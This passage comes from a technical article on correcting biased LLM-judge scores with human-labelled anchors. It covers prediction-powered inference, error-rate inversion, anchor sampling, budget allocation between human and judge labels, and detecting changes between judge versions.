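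A correction can also keep all the judge's categories without assuming they are equally spaced. Chen and colleagues replace each judge score with the average human result for the anchors that received it. For example, if people pass 20% of the anchors the judge scored 2 and 70% of those it scored 4, each 2 becomes 0.2 and each 4 becomes 0.7. In simulations where one step on the judge's scale was much larger than the other, this gave narrower intervals than using a single λ, and all the corrected methods were about equally reliable. The method needs enough anchors at every judge score.

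### Inverting the judge's errors

Epidemiologists have long had another correction for imperfect tests. It works from two error rates. In the table above, the judge passes 30 of the 52 texts that people pass, a sensitivity of 0.577, and fails 43 of the 48 that people fail, a specificity of 0.896. The share of texts that the judge passes is then

judge's share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

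Solving for the true share gives

true share = (judge's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this is (0.36 + 0.896 − 1) / 0.473 = 54%. The denominator is Youden's J. Dividing by it magnifies every error in the other estimates, so the margin is much wider than with the other methods:

| Method | Estimated share | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | 36% | 2 |
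| 100 human scores alone | 52% | 10 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 53% | 10 |
| Tuned version | 52% | 9 |
| Inverting the error rates | 54% | 18 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, inversion is always less precise than basic prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other chatbots, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a tenth of the human votes (41 to 49) as anchors. In three of the six tests, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true win rate. Inversion's intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, so they gave almost no information, while the tuned method's were 27 to 30 points wide. But a standard interval from the anchors alone would be only 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added no precision.

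Inversion also applies to ordinal scores, using a confusion matrix that records how often the judge gives each score for each human score. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 papers in six categories, from strong reject to strong accept, and a judge that avoided the extreme categories. On average, the judge rated 312 papers "weak accept", when the true number was 250. Inverting a matrix estimated from 200 anchors reduced the average to 265.

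That average covers ten simulated runs, and its standard error implies that a single run typically differed from it by about 37 papers. For three of the six categories, including both extremes, the corrected count from a single run would usually have been further from the true count than the uncorrected one. A six-category matrix has 30 separate quantities to estimate, and only about ten of the anchors were true strong accepts. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories or assuming that the judge is rarely off by more than one or two steps.

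They also worked out when inversion beats using the human labels alone. With unlimited judge scores and a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, inversion does better only if the judge is right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on the easier AlpacaEval comparisons.

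### Where the anchors come from

Prediction-powered inference requires the anchors (the texts scored by humans) to be a random sample of the texts whose average score the team wants to estimate. Using old human scores from a different mix of texts can make the estimate badly wrong.

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 90% of good texts and 30% of bad ones. If 75% of the anchors are good, it passes 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75% of them. Its two kinds of error cancel out, so prediction-powered inference applies no correction. If only half of the new texts are good, the judge passes 60% of them, and prediction-powered inference estimates that 60% are good. Inversion gives the correct share, (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 50%.

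Lee and colleagues prefer inversion for this reason. But inversion is correct only if the judge's error rates are the same on the anchors and the new texts. A judge that favours long answers will pass more bad answers when they are long, so its specificity would change if the new texts were longer or shorter than the anchors. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long answers, which requires more anchors. Having people score a fresh random sample of the new texts is safer than using either correction with old anchors.

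Random sampling can leave too few anchors at rare scores. A team can draw more anchors at those scores, as long as it records the sampling rates and weights the anchors accordingly. If the judge gave 100 of the 2,000 texts a score of 1, the team could draw 20 anchors from those and 80 from the other 1,900. Each of the 20 would then represent 5 texts, and each of the 80 about 24.

The corrected average estimates the average score that the people who scored the anchors would give to the full set of items. Two panels that disagree as much as SummEval's experts and crowdworkers would therefore produce different corrections, each with a valid interval for its own panel's average.

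### How many human labels to buy

The variance formula also shows how to divide a budget. Let m be the number of human labels, n the number of judge scores, and H and J the cost of each. The team wants to minimise

(SD of judge)² / n + (SD of difference)² / m

for a fixed total of mH + nJ. At the best split, another dollar reduces the variance by the same amount wherever the team spends it. A dollar buys 1/J judge scores, which reduce the first term by (SD of judge)² / (n²J), or 1/H human labels, which reduce the second by (SD of difference)² / (m²H). Setting these equal gives

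m / n = (SD of difference / SD of judge) × √(J / H)

At 33 cents per human label and half a cent per judge score, which are close to the costs of graduate annotators and of the more expensive judges, the worked example gives 0.89 × 0.123 = 0.11, or one human label for every nine judge scores. That example used one for every twenty and would cost $43. The same money could buy:

| Plan | Human labels | Judge scores | 95% margin |
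|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 130 | 0 | 0.172 |
| Worked example | 100 | 2,000 | 0.162 |
| Budget rule | 114 | 1,050 | 0.157 |

The precise split matters little, and at these prices the judge itself barely pays for its place. It is worth using only if

SD of difference + SD of judge × √(J / H) < SD of human scores

Here the left side is 0.91 and the right side is 1.0. The judge is more useful when human labels are expensive. If an examiner charges $10 per essay, the rule gives one human label for every 50 judge scores. A budget of $1,000 then gives a margin of 0.16 instead of 0.20.

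The rule requires the standard deviation of the differences, which a pilot of about 30 anchors can estimate roughly. The rule also explains why Divekar's gains levelled off at about 100 judge-scored queries per human-labelled one, since at that ratio nearly all the remaining variance comes from the human labels. If the goal is only an average, one human score on each of 300 texts is better than three on each of 100, because averaging three scores reduces the raters' noise but not the variation between texts. Several people should share the scoring so that the result doesn't depend on one rater's severity.

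### One correction for several systems

Suppose a team comparing ten chatbots collects human labels for answers from only one and uses them to estimate a mean offset for all ten. Adding the same offset, such as 0.4, to every chatbot's average judge score doesn't change the differences between them.

Inversion with shared error rates can be worse than no correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate. These are the estimates of its lead:

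| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Inversion, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Inversion, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate anchors | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges were much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma 3's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma 3, so it barely distinguished Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Using one set of error rates for both models divides the uncorrected difference by a single J. With Qwen's J, −12.7 / 0.38 is about −33. The correction therefore enlarged a difference that already had the wrong sign, and its 95% interval, −49 to −19, excluded both zero and the true difference.

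Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the resulting intervals were more than 95 points wide. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but overstated the lead, and most of its intervals narrowly missed the true value. With judges this weak, the method relies almost entirely on the human labels. If both judges used the same labelled questions, their similar errors may come from a single sample that was unrepresentative by chance.

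Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and sharing a correction only if the values are close. This check can miss a problem. On the mathematics questions, the difference in J between the two systems was within the range expected by chance for both judges. Even so, Gemma 3 appeared 6 to 9 points worse under the shared correction, with intervals that excluded zero, when the two systems were really 0.3 points apart.

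Some teams need to rank a new model before people have compared it with others. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is possible under certain assumptions. Its method, ANCHOR, uses older comparisons by people and LLM judges to estimate how strongly each judge responds to differences in human preference, and how measured features such as length and formatting bias it. ANCHOR then applies both estimates to the judges' verdicts on the new model. On Chatbot Arena, it estimated models' scores more accurately than the competing methods.

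ANCHOR assumes that each judge treats the new model as it treated the old ones, and that the measured features capture all of the judge's bias. Self-preference would break the second assumption if the new model came from the judge's family and the features missed the aspects of its style that the judge favors. The new model's outputs also have to resemble ones the judge has already compared. If every older answer was under 500 words, the data can't show how the judge treats 2,000-word answers. Zhou and colleagues also prove that more judge verdicts can't remove the uncertainty in the older models' human scores, so even a very large set of judge comparisons can't replace a small human sample.

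### When the judge changes

A new version of a judge needs a new correction but usually no new human labels, because the team can run it on the same anchors and compare its scores with the existing human scores. In Sunkavalli's data, switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 made the same essays look 133 points worse. Correcting each version separately with 100 anchors reduced the average false decline to 0.1 points, and 95% of single corrections were within 13 points.

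Detecting a change in a hosted judge takes even fewer texts. Sunkavalli rescored a fixed set of essays with the old and new versions and applied a paired t-test to the change in each essay's score. With 20 essays, each scored three times by both versions, the test had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five version changes. The fifth, a shift of only 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, needed about 100 essays. Tracking weighted kappa instead was less sensitive, and with 20 essays it detected the 133-point shift only 77% of the time.

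The number of texts to monitor depends on the smallest shift that would matter. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the team needs about

(2.8 × SD of the changes / smallest shift)²

texts. The changes in Sunkavalli's data had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of versions, so detecting a shift of 50 points would take at most 34 essays. A test of the average can still miss a change in scale compression, so the team should also compare the spread of the two sets of scores.

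Researchers can still make the comparison after the provider withdraws the old version if they saved its scores on the anchors from the start, along with the exact prompt and settings.
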